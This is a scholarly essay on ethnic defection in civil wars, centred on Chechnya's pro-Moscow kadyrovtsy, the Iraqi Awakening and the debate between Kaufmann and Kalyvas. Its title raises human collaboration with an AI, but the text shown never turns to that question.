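# Ethnic defection and collaboration across identity lines in civil wars, and whether shared humanity would prevent collaboration with an AI

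## What ethnic defection is and why it was thought to be rare

Political scientists use the term ethnic defection for cases in civil wars where members of an ethnic group take up arms against rebels who fight in that group's name. In 1995, during Chechnya's war to separate from Russia, the rebel leader Allaudin Khamzatov entered the village of a Chechen named Tovzayev and killed his father in front of the family. Within three months Tovzayev had raised a small force and killed Khamzatov in an ambush. In 2001 he was still fighting the rebels, whom he called bandits, on behalf of Mother Russia, and he was proud of an armoured jeep that the commander of Russian forces in the region had given him. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas retells the story from a newspaper report, as an example of revenge, in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*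 (2006).

A civil war is armed fighting inside a state between organisations whose members lived under the same government when the fighting began. The rebels are called insurgents, and the government or occupying power they fight is called the incumbent. Coethnics are members of the same ethnic group. Collaboration means any help to an armed side, from a meal or a piece of information to service under arms, and scholars of civil war use the word without implying blame. Most of the wars in question are irregular, meaning that they have no front lines and the insurgents hide among civilians. An American officer in an Afghan village complained that two people in ten there wanted to kill him and he had to work out which two. Local people often know who these people are, which is much of why an incumbent wants locals on its side.

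### The definition and its limits

The standard definition of ethnic defection comes from Kalyvas's *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (2008), which describes it as a process in which people who identify with an ethnic group join organisations "explicitly opposed to the national aspirations" of that group and eventually fight their own coethnics. Later studies that quote this definition word for word include Voller's *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection* and Souleimanov, Aliyev and Ratelle's *Defected and Loyal* (2016). Each part of the definition raises some difficulty.

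To count as defectors, people must still identify with their ethnic group. A Kurd who has come to think of himself simply as a Turk, and fights for Turkey as one, has changed groups rather than defected. In his 2006 book, Kalyvas held that defectors keep their ethnic identity but qualify it with words such as "moderate" or "loyal", or else move to some other dimension of identity. Voller agrees that they keep their ethnic identity and adds, following Huseyn Aliyev, that many justify themselves by "ethnic responsibility", a duty to defend the group's values against rebels who have strayed from them. But nobody can observe identification. People in a civil war have strong reasons to hide what they think, and Kalyvas warns against inferring beliefs from behaviour. For example, we can't tell from Tovzayev's talk of Mother Russia how Chechen he felt. In practice, researchers have to rely on a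 person's birth and language, and on how neighbours class them.

The phrase about national aspirations separates ethnic defection from collaboration in wars fought over other issues. In 1988 the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, took control of the Ené valley in Peru, and the peasants there "joined" it. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined local militias and fought the rebels. Their change of sides was not ethnic defection, because the Shining Path was fighting for a class revolution and no ethnic group's claim to a state or self-rule was at stake.

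The last part, fighting against coethnics, makes the 2008 definition narrow. It excludes informers, as well as clerks and voters who merely accept the state's authority. In 2006 Kalyvas had used "defection" more broadly, for any active collaboration with the rival side, including informing. Informing can do more harm than fighting, and the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were satisfied with one or two secret helpers in a government-controlled hamlet. But an informer works alone and in secret, and may go on living among the people he betrays, while an ethnic defector under the 2008 definition carries a weapon against his own people, usually in the open.

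Deserters are not ethnic defectors either. Souleimanov and colleagues point out that deserters lay down their arms and go home, whereas defectors remain in the war and risk their lives every day. An ethnic defector need not have been a rebel. Tovzayev took up arms because of what the rebels did to his family, and nothing in his story suggests that he had ever served with them. Side-switching, by contrast, means that a fighter or an armed group moves from one side to the other, whatever the ethnicities involved. Chinese Communists who went over to the Nationalists after losing factional quarrels switched sides without crossing an ethnic line. So does a separatist who leaves one rebel organisation for a rival of the same people with the same national aims. The kadyrovtsy, the pro-Moscow Chechen paramilitaries who took in many former insurgents, included men who were both side-switchers and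 ethnic defectors.

Rebel territory often contains other ethnic groups, which may back the government from the start because they fear rule by the rebels' group. This is not ethnic defection, since they have no coethnics among the rebels to betray. Communities that share a language with the rebels but not a religion or a history are harder to classify. The rebels may see them as part of their own ethnic group while the communities themselves do not, so whether their militias consist of defectors depends on whose definition of the group one accepts.

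### The case for fixed loyalties

The leading account of ethnic war in the 1990s left little room for men like Tovzayev. Its strongest statement came in 1996 from the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, who examined how outsiders could end such wars in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*. Optimists proposed power-sharing, international administration or the rebuilding of wider civic identities. Pessimists replied that ethnic wars express primordial hatreds that no outsider can reduce. Kaufmann's argument is hard to dismiss because it does not require primordial hatred. He reasoned that a solution need not depend on what caused the war, because loyalties harden once the killing is under way, even if politicians manufactured the enmity only a year earlier between people who had intermarried for generations.

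He gives several reasons. Massacres and the nationalist propaganda around them harden identities, so appeals across the ethnic line stop working. People who care little about ethnicity cannot stay out, because militants on their own side punish them for holding back and gunmen on the other side attack them whatever their opinions. Ethnicity is also easy to establish from names, speech, official records and what neighbours know. Each side can therefore treat it as a reliable sign of loyalty, and has no good reason to trust members of the other group, let alone arm them. Mixed settlement makes all of this worse, because each community sees the other's defensive measures as preparations for attack.

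It follows that ethnic wars differ in kind from ideological ones. In an ideological war, both sides compete for the same peasants, and a land reform or a show of strength can win over a village. In an ethnic war, each side can recruit only from its own group, so campaigns to win the other group's "hearts and minds" are wasted. Kaufmann concluded that safety comes from separating the groups into territories they can defend, through partition or far-reaching autonomy. Ethnic defection on any scale would undermine the central premise of this argument, that ethnic loyalties are fixed.

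The idea mattered for counterinsurgency. In 2006 the defence analyst Stephen Biddle wrote that the war in Iraq was a communal civil war, with dynamics very different from those of a Maoist people's war like Vietnam. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the normal remedy in counterinsurgency is to build up the state, but if one ethnic group has captured the state, this gives the minority more reason to support the rebels.

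Some later evidence favours the older view. *Ethnicity, the State, and the Duration of Civil Wars* (Wucherpfennig, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) uses data linking rebel organisations to ethnic groups, including whether the state had excluded those groups from power. It finds considerable support for the idea that past exclusion helps rebels, because the grievances increase solidarity and make individual fighters more willing to make sacrifices. *Recruitment and Allegiance* (Gates, 2002) presents a formal model in which ethnicity, geography and ideology help deter defection inside a rebel group. Both results suggest that ethnic ties can discourage defection without making it impossible, since even fighters who will sacrifice more than others have a limit.

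Defection is also lopsided. Hundreds of fighters from the PKK, the Kurdish insurgents in Turkey, have gone over to the Turkish state, but ethnic Turks would be hard to find in the PKK's ranks, as Kalyvas observed and Souleimanov and colleagues repeat. In that war, Kaufmann seems right that insurgents cannot recruit from the group that dominates the state. His critics have mostly attacked the other half of his claim, that the state cannot recruit from the insurgents' group.

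### Kalyvas's reply

Kalyvas began his 2008 article by discussing the habit of treating an ethnic group as a single actor. Wars are fought by organisations that claim to act for Kurds or Tamils, not by the whole group. How many people support such an organisation is a question for research, and the number is often small. In Lebanon's fifteen years of civil war, according to figures in his 2006 book, between 90,000 and 100,000 people ever belonged to a militia, close to 3 per cent of the population, and less than 20 per cent actively supported any faction. In Bosnia many men carried a gun because the army of their denomination had conscripted them. *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, by James Fearon and David Laitin, reviews case studies in which people who seem to follow ethnic leaders are often pursuing local or personal quarrels that have little to do with ethnic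 antipathy. If the group and the organisation are this loosely connected, a person can turn against the organisation without feeling any differently about the group.

Kaufmann allowed that war changes people, but only by pushing them towards their own side. Kalyvas also replied that many people enter a war long after it has started, for reasons the war itself created, and that some of these reasons lead them to join the other side. Revenge is a strong one. The killing of his father hardened Tovzayev, as Kaufmann would predict, but against Chechen rebels. Violence between groups may well unite each group, but insurgents also kill, tax and humiliate their own people, and Kaufmann's argument barely accounts for the effects of that.

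Kalyvas then argued that the best predictors of ethnic defection are each side's territorial control and how much violence the insurgents have already committed.

Territorial control is the degree to which one side can police and protect an area and keep its rival out. Kalyvas explains in the 2006 book that the side in control can find and punish its opponents, which makes resistance dangerous, and can protect its helpers from the rival's revenge, which makes collaboration safer. It can also register the inhabitants, watch newcomers, and deliver land, wages or lower rents that it could only promise from a distance. People take local strength as a sign of who will win, and few want to join the losing side. Over time, the young join the only army they have known, their families follow them, and the enemy's reprisals against a "disloyal" district push the remaining neutrals toward the side in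 control. In the sequence Kalyvas describes, insurgents take a village, by force or with the villagers' blessing, and collaboration with them rises. The army then drives them out by purely military means, and collaboration with the army rises, even if the villagers still prefer the insurgents. If the army stays long enough, the villagers' preferences may shift as well.

The strongest evidence for this comes from forced resettlement in South Vietnam. The government and its American allies moved peasants out of contested areas into camps, and the peasants resented it so much that many began to sympathise with the Vietcong. Yet the camps never became a security problem, and most of the refugees collaborated with the authorities, which is hard to explain if behaviour follows loyalty.

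Still, the refugees were Vietnamese under a Vietnamese government, and they mostly kept quiet, which is far less than shooting at one's coethnics. Many of the book's examples come from wars without an ethnic divide, such as those in Greece and Spain, and Kalyvas calls the record anecdotal. He also grants that the causation runs both ways, since villagers who like the insurgents help them take control. Country-level statistics are of little use here, because a data set with one row per rebellion does not show who switched sides in which village. Better tests need local data, and *Micro Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) describes researchers' sustained effort to collect them.

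The other predictor is earlier violence by the insurgents. In the rest of the theory violence deters defection, but that depends on whether the insurgents can still carry out their threats. While they hold an area, the memory of their killings keeps people obedient. When they lose it, the same killings leave relatives with a grudge and survivors who fear the insurgents' return, and the incumbent is now there to arm them. In Mozambique the insurgents had murdered many village headmen, and the Portuguese colonial authorities armed the remaining ones because these men feared being murdered too.

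However, defectors need someone to arm them, and Kalyvas stressed in the 2008 article that ethnic defection can begin with an organisation's demand for collaborators, with individuals wishing to change sides only afterwards. The organisation must be able to run such a complex operation, and the incumbent must want to rule the rebels' ethnic group. If an army sets out to kill or expel everyone in that group, would-be defectors cannot change sides, and Kaufmann's prediction should hold.

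Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of war is typical, and what makes a war one kind or the other. In *Ethnic Cleavages and Irregular War*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) called the older view the "ethnic war model" and argued that Iraq did not fit it. They argued that the fighting between Sunni and Shia militias resulted to an important extent from the American occupation, and not only from old sectarian divisions. Vietnam also had deep ethnic divisions and did not fit the model either. They concluded that an ethnic conflict need not become an ethnic war, and that whether it does depends largely on how the state acts. On this reading, Kaufmann described a real pattern but attributed to ethnicity something that is partly a result of policy.

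Kalyvas's distinction between groups and organisations also raises a problem for his own vocabulary. Calling Tovzayev a defector implies that he owed the rebels something because he was Chechen, which is what the rebels would have said. Voller concedes that the word lumps together very different people and may sound like a moral judgement, since these fighters may believe that they are serving their own people. He keeps it because it reflects how governments see the militias that they recruit from a rebel population. A deeper problem is that the definition treats an ethnic group's national aspirations as settled, when in many of these wars the group's members are fighting each other partly over those aspirations.

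## Chechnya: former rebels in Moscow's service

By 1999 Chechens were already fighting one another over what kind of country they wanted. Russia had withdrawn its army in 1996, after a war of nearly two years that killed tens of thousands of people, leaving Chechnya independent in practice. President Aslan Maskhadov led a secular government that several heroes of the war refused to obey. The best known of them, Shamil Basayev, headed a minority of Salafi jihadists who wanted an Islamic state and considered Maskhadov godless. In August 1999 Basayev's men invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan, hoping to start an uprising across the North Caucasus, but Russian and Dagestani forces expelled them in less than a month. In September bombs in apartment buildings in Moscow and elsewhere killed almost 300 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Swept Under* (2002). Russia blamed Chechens,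 and the second war began.

Akhmad Kadyrov changed sides after the invasion of Dagestan. He had studied Islamic theology in Soviet Uzbekistan and in Jordan, had fought for the separatists in the first war and declared jihad on Russia, and had then become grand mufti, the republic's senior Muslim cleric. He was a Sufi, loyal to Chechnya's traditional Islam, and a stubborn opponent of the Salafis. In May 1999 an attempt on his life killed five of his bodyguards, including three of his nephews. When he broke with the separatist leadership, he let the Russian army take Gudermes, Chechnya's second city, without resistance. He said he wanted to save the Chechen people from annihilation.

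If Kadyrov meant what he said, he is a clear case of what Huseyn Aliyev calls ethnic responsibility, since he believed he was protecting Chechens from rebels who had led them astray. But he also had a personal reason to want the jihadists gone if he blamed them for the attempt on his life, and Moscow soon made him head of its Chechen administration. His motives may well have been mixed, and his public statements can't show how much each one mattered.

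### How Moscow built Chechen units

Moscow needed Kadyrov because its own troops could not tell rebels from other Chechens. By the spring of 2000 they held most of Chechnya, at least nominally, and the rebels had withdrawn to the mountains in the south. Russian soldiers surrounded villages and searched them house by house, in operations called *zachistki*, or sweeps. Without local informants, they treated almost every male between 16 and 60 as a suspect, as Souleimanov and colleagues describe. Thousands of Chechens joined the insurgents to avenge what the soldiers did, and thousands more helped the insurgents.

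Artillery fire was even less selective, and Siroky and Dzutsati describe barrages at random intervals on random days, with no evidence that the enemy was moving. They argue that armies find it harder to gather intelligence in forested country where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, a description that fits southern Chechnya well. A Russian general who served in the republic in 2004 said the troops were so busy protecting themselves that they almost never met the guerrillas.

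Vladimir Putin said openly that he valued Kadyrov for his contacts among the people still resisting. Kadyrov concentrated on rebel commanders, persuading some and threatening others. Those who took his side included the commander of the separatist president's guard, the former commander of that president's special force and the head of the security council. A commander who came over usually brought his fighters with him, most of them from his own clan. Many ordinary fighters therefore followed a relative into defecting rather than making a separate decision.

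The kadyrovtsy began as Akhmad Kadyrov's personal security service, with no legal status. From 2003 the Chechen Interior Ministry gradually absorbed them. Other Chechens fought for Russia in units outside Kadyrov's control, including the OMON, a special police force, and two special battalions called Vostok and Zapad (East and West). After Akhmad was assassinated in May 2004, his son Ramzan took over, informally at first and officially from 2007, and brought most of these men under his command.

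In 2001 Vladimir Kolesnikov, Russia's deputy prosecutor general, estimated that former rebels made up 60 per cent of the republic's Interior Ministry ranks in Grozny, the capital, and officials believed that the share reached 80 per cent in some districts. Kolesnikov cited internal sources, but he was complaining that the districts recruited by family connection without checking anyone's past, so he had no reason to understate the share. His estimate covers the police, not the kadyrovtsy, of whom Souleimanov and colleagues say only that most were former insurgents. Russia's interior minister, Vladimir Rushaylo, inspected the kadyrovtsy in 2000 and remarked that everybody was there except Basayev and Khattab, an Arab jihadist who fought alongside Basayev.

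Even by Kolesnikov's figures, between a fifth and two fifths of these policemen had never been rebels. Like Tovzayev, they had no former comrades to betray and no rebel experience to offer.

### Russian and Chechen sweeps compared

Between 2000 and 2005, Russian soldiers carried out some sweeps on their own and pro-Russian Chechens carried out others. The political scientist Jason Lyall used this variation in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010) to test whether the soldiers' ethnicity affected what the insurgents did next. In a standard sweep, soldiers isolated and surrounded a settlement, checked identity papers, searched houses, and detained or killed suspected insurgents or forced them to withdraw. The larger Chechen sweeps typically involved several hundred men and lasted three to five days.

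Commanders did not assign villages at random, so a simple comparison of Chechen and Russian sweeps would mislead. If commanders sent Chechens mainly to places where the insurgency was already weak, attacks would look lower afterwards whatever the soldiers did. Lyall dealt with this by matching each village that Chechens swept with one that Russians swept, choosing pairs that were similar in the respects thought to affect later violence. If the pairs are alike, a difference in later attacks should come from who did the sweeping.

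Attacks fell by about 40 per cent after Chechen sweeps relative to similar Russian-only operations. After Russian sweeps, attacks rose by 7 per cent and the insurgents retaliated much faster, according to a summary from Lyall's publisher in Good Authority's *Ethnic identity and insurgent violence* (2010). The 40 per cent figure compares one kind of sweep with another, so it doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without a sweep.

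Lyall's main explanation is that Chechen soldiers had a "coethnicity advantage". They had relatives, in-laws and old neighbours throughout the republic who could tell them which young men had joined the rebels in the mountains. These connections also made their threats against the families of people who helped the rebels more believable. Chechen officers could find out who those people were and where their families lived, which Russian officers often could not. The threats were typically to kidnap and torture a suspect's relatives unless he gave up fighting.

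This finding counts against the expectation that a shared identity protects people from one another. The soldiers used the ties of kinship and acquaintance that should have held Chechens together to identify whom to seize. Selective violence, which targets particular people for what they are believed to have done, requires this kind of local knowledge, which the Russians had little of.

Lyall considered other explanations and found two of them hard to reconcile with the evidence. One is Chechen solidarity, for instance that insurgents held their fire because they did not want to shoot other Chechens. That seems unlikely given how these units treated insurgents' families. The other is that Chechen units used different tactics. This is harder to separate from Lyall's own account, because a tactic such as kidnapping a suspect's brother works only for soldiers who know who the brother is. Russian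 soldiers were less accurate in choosing targets, but they were certainly not gentler. Souleimanov and colleagues mention dozens of mass graves holding hundreds of Chechen men, many of whose bodies show signs of torture.

Lyall calls the evidence for the coethnicity advantage "tentative" and allows for a second mechanism, the soldiers' own experience as insurgents. Many of the Chechen soldiers were former rebels who knew the hideouts, the methods and the names of men still fighting, and would have known them whatever their ethnicity. Separating the two mechanisms would require comparing Chechen units full of former rebels with Chechen units whose members had never rebelled, which is difficult because such a high share of the soldiers were former rebels.

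Colombia's war did not run along ethnic lines, so it offers indirect evidence on whether defectors are useful apart from their ethnicity. Kalyvas reviews research by Gonzalo Vargas on Barrancabermeja, a city where right-wing paramilitaries took several neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas. Vargas found that the paramilitaries got their intelligence mainly from guerrilla defectors and much less from civilians. They could pick out particular victims even in areas that the guerrillas nearly controlled, which Kalyvas's original model did not predict. Former insurgents can thus supply good intelligence without an ethnic advantage, and some of the effect that Lyall attributes to Chechen networks may have come from the men's past as rebels.

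### Doubts about the comparison

The policy of replacing Russian soldiers with Chechens, known as Chechenization, moved quickly. By late 2002, according to a local observer, mostly Chechens went on raids with the district military commands, and by about 2005 Chechen units had replaced the Russian army as the main force against the insurgents. Chechen sweeps were therefore more common late in the war, when the insurgents had already lost many men. A fair comparison of Chechen and Russian sweeps has to pair operations from about the same time, as well as from similar villages. Otherwise, the Chechen sweeps will seem to have caused a decline in the insurgency that was already under way.

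Lyall (2009), an earlier study of the same war, compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. This contradicts most earlier theories and studies, which had concluded that indiscriminate violence backfires because it creates grievances and drives victims to the rebels. If Lyall is right, an army could reduce attacks in Chechnya without identifying individual rebels, and the claim by Souleimanov and colleagues that indiscriminate violence was counterproductive needs qualifying. But their claim concerns recruitment across the whole republic, while Lyall counted attacks near particular villages, so his count could miss attacks by men who joined the rebels after their villages were shelled and fought elsewhere.

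Statisticians have since questioned the pairing of villages in that earlier article. The shelled and unshelled villages looked almost perfectly balanced when Lyall checked one characteristic at a time. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) introduced a way to check all the characteristics together and found significant imbalance. This could happen if, for example, both groups had the same number of small villages and the same number of mountain villages, but the small villages were nearly all in the mountains in one group and nearly all on the plain in the other. The averages would match even though the villages were very different. The test concerned shelling rather than sweeps, so it does not refute the 40 per cent figure, but any study that matches Chechen villages on their averages runs the same risk.

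A fall in local attacks may also mean that the insurgents have left. After suicide bombers attacked the Moscow metro in 2010, Lyall wrote in comments published by Good Authority that the remaining insurgents had moved into Ingushetia and Dagestan to escape the militias and had joined local groups there. He estimated that some 20,000 Chechens had defected to the Russian side out of disillusionment, greed and intimidation, and described the insurgency as a shell of its former self. He did not think the peace was secure, because the militias' brutality was creating new grievances and driving a few more recruits to join the insurgents in the forest every summer. The Congressional Research Service's *Stability in Russia's Chechnya and Other Regions of the North Caucasus* reports that casualties among civilians and officials were still rising across the region in 2010, after more than a thousand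 sweeps.

In the longer run the violence did decline. Small Wars Journal's *The Other Side of the COIN* cites 525 people killed or wounded in the whole North Caucasus in 2014 and about 260 in 2015, a small fraction of the numbers at the height of the war. It credits the Russian victory to terror against the population. This is compatible with Lyall's explanation, since the Chechen soldiers in his study used their local knowledge mostly to choose which families to terrorise. The two accounts differ over whether Russia could have won by terror without Chechens to direct it. Around 80,000 Russian troops remained in the republic to support the Chechen units, so neither account can be tested against a case where only one of the two forces was present.

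### How the kadyrovtsy prevented double defection

A government that arms former rebels risks double defection, in which someone who has switched sides switches back. Russian officers constantly worried that the new recruits were still helping their old comrades, and they kept arresting dozens of former insurgents every month despite official amnesties. Double defection is common enough elsewhere to justify some worry. Reliable figures are scarce because governments prefer to hide such failures, and because a man who returns to the rebels, or spies for them from inside, may go undetected for years or die without a trial.

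In Chechnya, however, former rebels extremely rarely went back to the rebels, according to the people whom Souleimanov and colleagues interviewed. They asked why, since a man who has betrayed one side under pressure might well betray the next. They start from a model by the economist Eli Berman, in which a fighter stays as long as comradeship, reputation and a safe life with his family are worth more to him than what the other side offers, and leaves otherwise. They argue that the Chechen authorities used three methods to manipulate both sides of this comparison, so that going back to the rebels became ruinous.

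The first and most common was to punish relatives. If a former insurgent rejoined the rebels, or even gave them food, clothing or medicine, the kadyrovtsy claimed the right to kill him and members of his family. A 2004 Russian magazine report quoted in the article describes how this worked at recruitment. A man came to Ramzan Kadyrov saying that enemies were hunting him and that he had nowhere else to go. Kadyrov's people checked his story and, if they believed it, told him to bring three more people, usually relatives. He received an identity card, a weapon and often a car. If the story turned out to be false, they killed him and all three relatives. Families therefore had a strong reason to watch their own men, which greatly reduced the monitoring the authorities had to do themselves.

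The second was the initiation killing, which Chechens called "taking blood upon oneself." The authorities ordered a new recruit to kill an alleged insurgent, or an insurgent's relative or supporter. The killing took place during a sweep or in a detention camp, and sometimes in the recruit's own village. The authorities often forbade him to wear a mask. If he killed in a camp, where no villager could see him, they leaked his name.

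This worked because of the blood feud. Under Chechen custom, the family of a murdered man may take revenge on the killer or his male relatives, forgiveness is rare, and the obligation can last for years. A recruit who had killed in this way put himself, his brothers and his cousins in danger, and only the kadyrovtsy were strong enough to protect them. The dead man's relatives usually did not dare to retaliate while the killer served in a unit backed by the Russian army, but they could if he left. The killing also made his family supporters of the pro-Moscow side, whatever they had thought of it before, because their safety now depended on its survival.

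The third method extended this to combat. When a defector killed an insurgent in a skirmish, the authorities made sure the dead man's family learned who had done it. The fighting took place in remote forests with few witnesses, so interviewees inferred that the names had come from the authorities' side. The names then spread by rumour, which people in the region jokingly call the "village telephone". Sometimes the authorities named the killer publicly by awarding him money, a medal or an apartment, an honour interviewees called "the kiss of death". Most counterinsurgents hide their fighters' names to protect them, but Souleimanov and colleagues think the Chechen authorities exposed theirs deliberately.

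The evidence for the three methods is uneven. Human rights groups and journalists had also documented attacks on relatives. The evidence for initiation killings comes mainly from former kadyrovtsy and from Mairbek Vatchagayev, a Chechen scholar. Hard data on the deliberate leaks are lacking, by the article's own account, and some of what its witnesses said about who spread the names was speculation. A killer's identity might have come out without a deliberate leak, since Chechnya is a small society with close family ties.

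The methods' effect is also hard to judge, because returning to a losing insurgency would have been unattractive anyway. Kalyvas's argument about territorial control predicts few double defections where the incumbent is this strong. Souleimanov and colleagues partly accept this, naming the insurgents' weakness as one of two conditions that made the methods work. The other was the clan structure of Chechen society, so they do not expect the same methods to appear everywhere.

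### Khambiyev's surrender

Magomed Khambiyev was defence minister in President Maskhadov's separatist government and one of his closest associates. When the kadyrovtsy and federal forces failed to catch him, they seized about 40 of his relatives (some estimates run as high as 200) and threatened to kill them unless he gave himself up. Khambiyev negotiated with the authorities and the elders of his clan, and surrendered in March 2004.

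Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation that monitored the war, wrote that he had no other choice. It added that Chechens would have found any other decision incomprehensible or unacceptable, since a man who sacrificed his relatives' lives to stay free would have broken their unwritten laws. The rules of Chechen society thus required a leader of the Chechen national cause to surrender to its enemies. Kadyrov's men used his attachment to his relatives to override his attachment to other Chechens, which they did not have to weaken.

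Maskhadov faced the same pressure and did not give in, although the kadyrovtsy abducted several of his close relatives, including sisters in their late seventies. Souleimanov and colleagues say that many other commanders gave in, but they give no count of those who refused, so we can't work out how often taking hostages succeeded.

Khambiyev's surrender also shows how loosely people use the word "defection" in this war. A rebel who lays down his arms has demobilised, and he becomes an ethnic defector only if he goes on to fight for the other side. Souleimanov and colleagues discuss Khambiyev under the heading of forced defection, but they describe a capitulation. In Chechnya, rebels who surrendered often did go on to fight for the other side, because they needed protection and the kadyrovtsy offered it in return for service. Still, some of the thousands who accepted amnesties must have gone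 home and stayed there.

### How much of the defection was forced

Few of the men who changed sides in Chechnya did so freely. Some hated the jihadists or had scores to settle with particular commanders. Others needed the pay, since service with the kadyrovtsy was the only source of income for hundreds of men in the ruined republic. Many wanted safety from the Russian army, because a kadyrovets and his family were far less likely to disappear in a sweep. Some joined because armed men were holding their relatives. These motives overlap. A man who joins so that Russian soldiers will not kidnap his brother is under duress even if nobody has threatened him in particular.

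The Russian generals made the pressure worse, probably without meaning to. The amnesties excluded some men who had taken part in fighting or terrorist attacks, and the army used the exceptions to detain men who had surrendered in good faith. A former rebel who tried to live quietly at home could still face prison or torture. His surest protection was to join a Chechen unit on the Russian side, which gave him a card, a gun and a patron.

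Souleimanov and colleagues conclude that a significant number of former insurgents defected "rather involuntarily", and that earlier writers had been too quick to assume that the kadyrovtsy were loyal. They interviewed only 23 people: three former members of the kadyrovtsy or the Chechen police, twelve Chechen émigrés in Europe with first-hand experience, such as relatives of kadyrovtsy or former insurgents, and eight scholars, human rights workers and journalists. They held the interviews in Moscow and in European and Turkish cities between 2007 and 2014, mostly about events from 2000 to 2005. They worked from notes because the interviewees refused to be recorded, and they gave their Chechen sources pseudonyms. A related book by Souleimanov and Aliyev, reviewed by ten Dam (2021), relies on similar material, mostly anonymous interviews in the diaspora.

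The researchers had good reasons to find interviewees through contacts in the insurgency and the diaspora, since leaving the kadyrovtsy was dangerous and talking about them was more so. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative. It probably overstates how much of the defection was forced. People who had fled Chechnya were more likely to have suffered under the kadyrovtsy, and a former member seeking asylum has good reason to say that he served against his will. Men who joined willingly and did well out of it were still in Chechnya and did not give interviews. Still, it is unlikely that the accounts of coercion were entirely invented.

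The article reports that the groups of interviewees largely agreed. That is reassuring, but the groups were not independent. Émigrés, journalists and activists who follow Chechnya read the same reports and often know the same people, and the rumours that the authorities spread would have reached all of them.

Other sources confirm the central method. Human Rights Watch's *What Your Children Do Will Touch Upon You* documents the burning of houses belonging to insurgents' families, which surged in 2008, several years after the period the interviews cover. Chechen security men continued to target families after the insurgency ended. Meduza's *Guilty by blood* (2017) describes the Bakharchiyev family, whose son Zelimkhan had gone to Syria. Security men summoned the family at least once a month to ask the same questions and to insult them, including the sick father, for having raised him badly.

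The Chechen defectors are still relevant to the dispute between Kaufmann and Kalyvas, since Russia did recruit from the rebels' ethnic group in useful numbers. But forced defection is poor evidence that ethnic loyalty was weak beforehand. A man who changes sides to save forty relatives may have been a convinced nationalist until that day. The authorities clearly did not trust persuasion to keep him, or they would not have made new recruits kill in front of their neighbours.

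Over time, the feuds that followed these killings led families to take sides according to who had killed whom, and independence hardly mattered to many of them any more. Lyall describes the result as a muted struggle among Chechens that replaced the open war of secession against Russia.

### Chechens on both sides in Ukraine

Russia sent Chechen units to Ukraine when it invaded in February 2022, and the authorities in Grozny have recruited for them with methods they had used before. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that security agents began forcing men to sign military contracts at the end of 2022, and that every district was told to look for "targets". The account comes from Said-Ali Abubakirov, who leads the opposition movement NIYSO and has an interest in discrediting the government, but he also cites leaked group chats in which agents called the future volunteers "candidates".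 Official totals of volunteers are probably too high, because they count a man again when he renews his contract. The units have continued to need regular reinforcement, and the authorities have kept looking for men.

These recruits are not ethnic defectors in the sense their fathers' generation was, because they serve a state that has ruled Chechnya for two decades and most of the people they fight are Ukrainians. Coercion has even less to do with changing anyone's allegiance than it did in 2004. The authorities need soldiers for a distant front, and a man who enlists to protect his family doesn't have to turn against a cause he once fought for.

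But some of the people they face are Chechens. Exiles formed two volunteer battalions on Ukraine's side in 2014, when the war in the east began, and named them after Dzhokhar Dudayev, the first separatist president, and Sheikh Mansur, who led resistance to Russia in the eighteenth century. More volunteers joined after the full invasion, including a unit under the separatist government in exile. These volunteers fight for a foreign state and against other Chechens, which looks like treason from Grozny. They see themselves as continuing the war for independence that Kadyrov abandoned in 1999, and by Kalyvas's definition the defectors are still the Chechens on the Russian side.

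## Iraq and Kashmir: insurgents who changed sides under attack from other insurgents

In western Iraq, most of the pressure on insurgents to change sides came from other insurgents, rather than from the state as in Chechnya. After the American invasion of 2003, nationalists, tribesmen and jihadists from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority all fought the occupation, often as allies. But the jihadists of al-Qaeda in Iraq treated other Sunnis brutally and seized the income from local smuggling. Between 2004 and early 2006, Sunnis in Anbar province made at least four failed attempts to break with al-Qaeda and work with American forces.

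*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) reconstructs these attempts from interviews with American and allied officers. In early 2004 the Albu Nimr, a large and cohesive tribe, offered to supply local police in exchange for money, weapons and support. The Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to work with them, while most of the other troops in Anbar concentrated on Fallujah. Al-Qaeda counterattacked in the middle of the year and killed many tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In 2005 another tribe, the Albu Mahal, formed a force called the Hamza Brigade around the town of al-Qaim, and al-Qaeda drove it out by September. That autumn American commandos recruited some of the survivors into the Desert Protectors. This group broke up because the Americans insisted that its members serve away from home, and about a third resigned.

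The last failure was the Anbar People's Council, which seventeen tribal elders founded in late 2005. Its leaders and many of its members were insurgents from the 1920s Brigade, a prominent Sunni guerrilla faction. The council had wide popular support and sent its men into the police. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police recruitment drive, killing seventy people. By the end of the month al-Qaeda had also killed almost half of the founding elders, and the council disbanded.

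### The Awakening and the Sons of Iraq

The attempt that lasted began in autumn 2006 in Ramadi, the capital of Anbar. Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, whose tribe was smaller than the Albu Nimr, agreed to help American forces if they protected his people. The local American commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland, was already trying small bases and foot patrols among the population instead of large fortified camps. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the "surge" of about 30,000 additional soldiers, and General David Petraeus made methods like MacFarland's standard across Iraq.

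Sattar's movement, known as the Awakening, then spread to Baghdad and much of central Iraq. The Americans signed up local units as Sons of Iraq and paid $300 a month per fighter. By the end of 2007 the Sons of Iraq had 100,000 members under more than 200 contracts, so their pay came to about $30 million a month. Not all of them had been insurgents, but Biddle and colleagues conclude that most of the secular Sunni insurgency joined that year.

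Al-Qaeda tried to destroy the new alliance as it had destroyed earlier ones. It killed Sattar with a bomb in 2007, and insurgents assassinated other leaders, attacked checkpoints and bombed recruitment drives. This time American troops were close enough to help, and the movement survived. Its members knew their former allies' names, safe houses, bomb workshops and booby traps, so American forces could target them much more accurately. Each success gave the remaining insurgents another reason to seek a deal.

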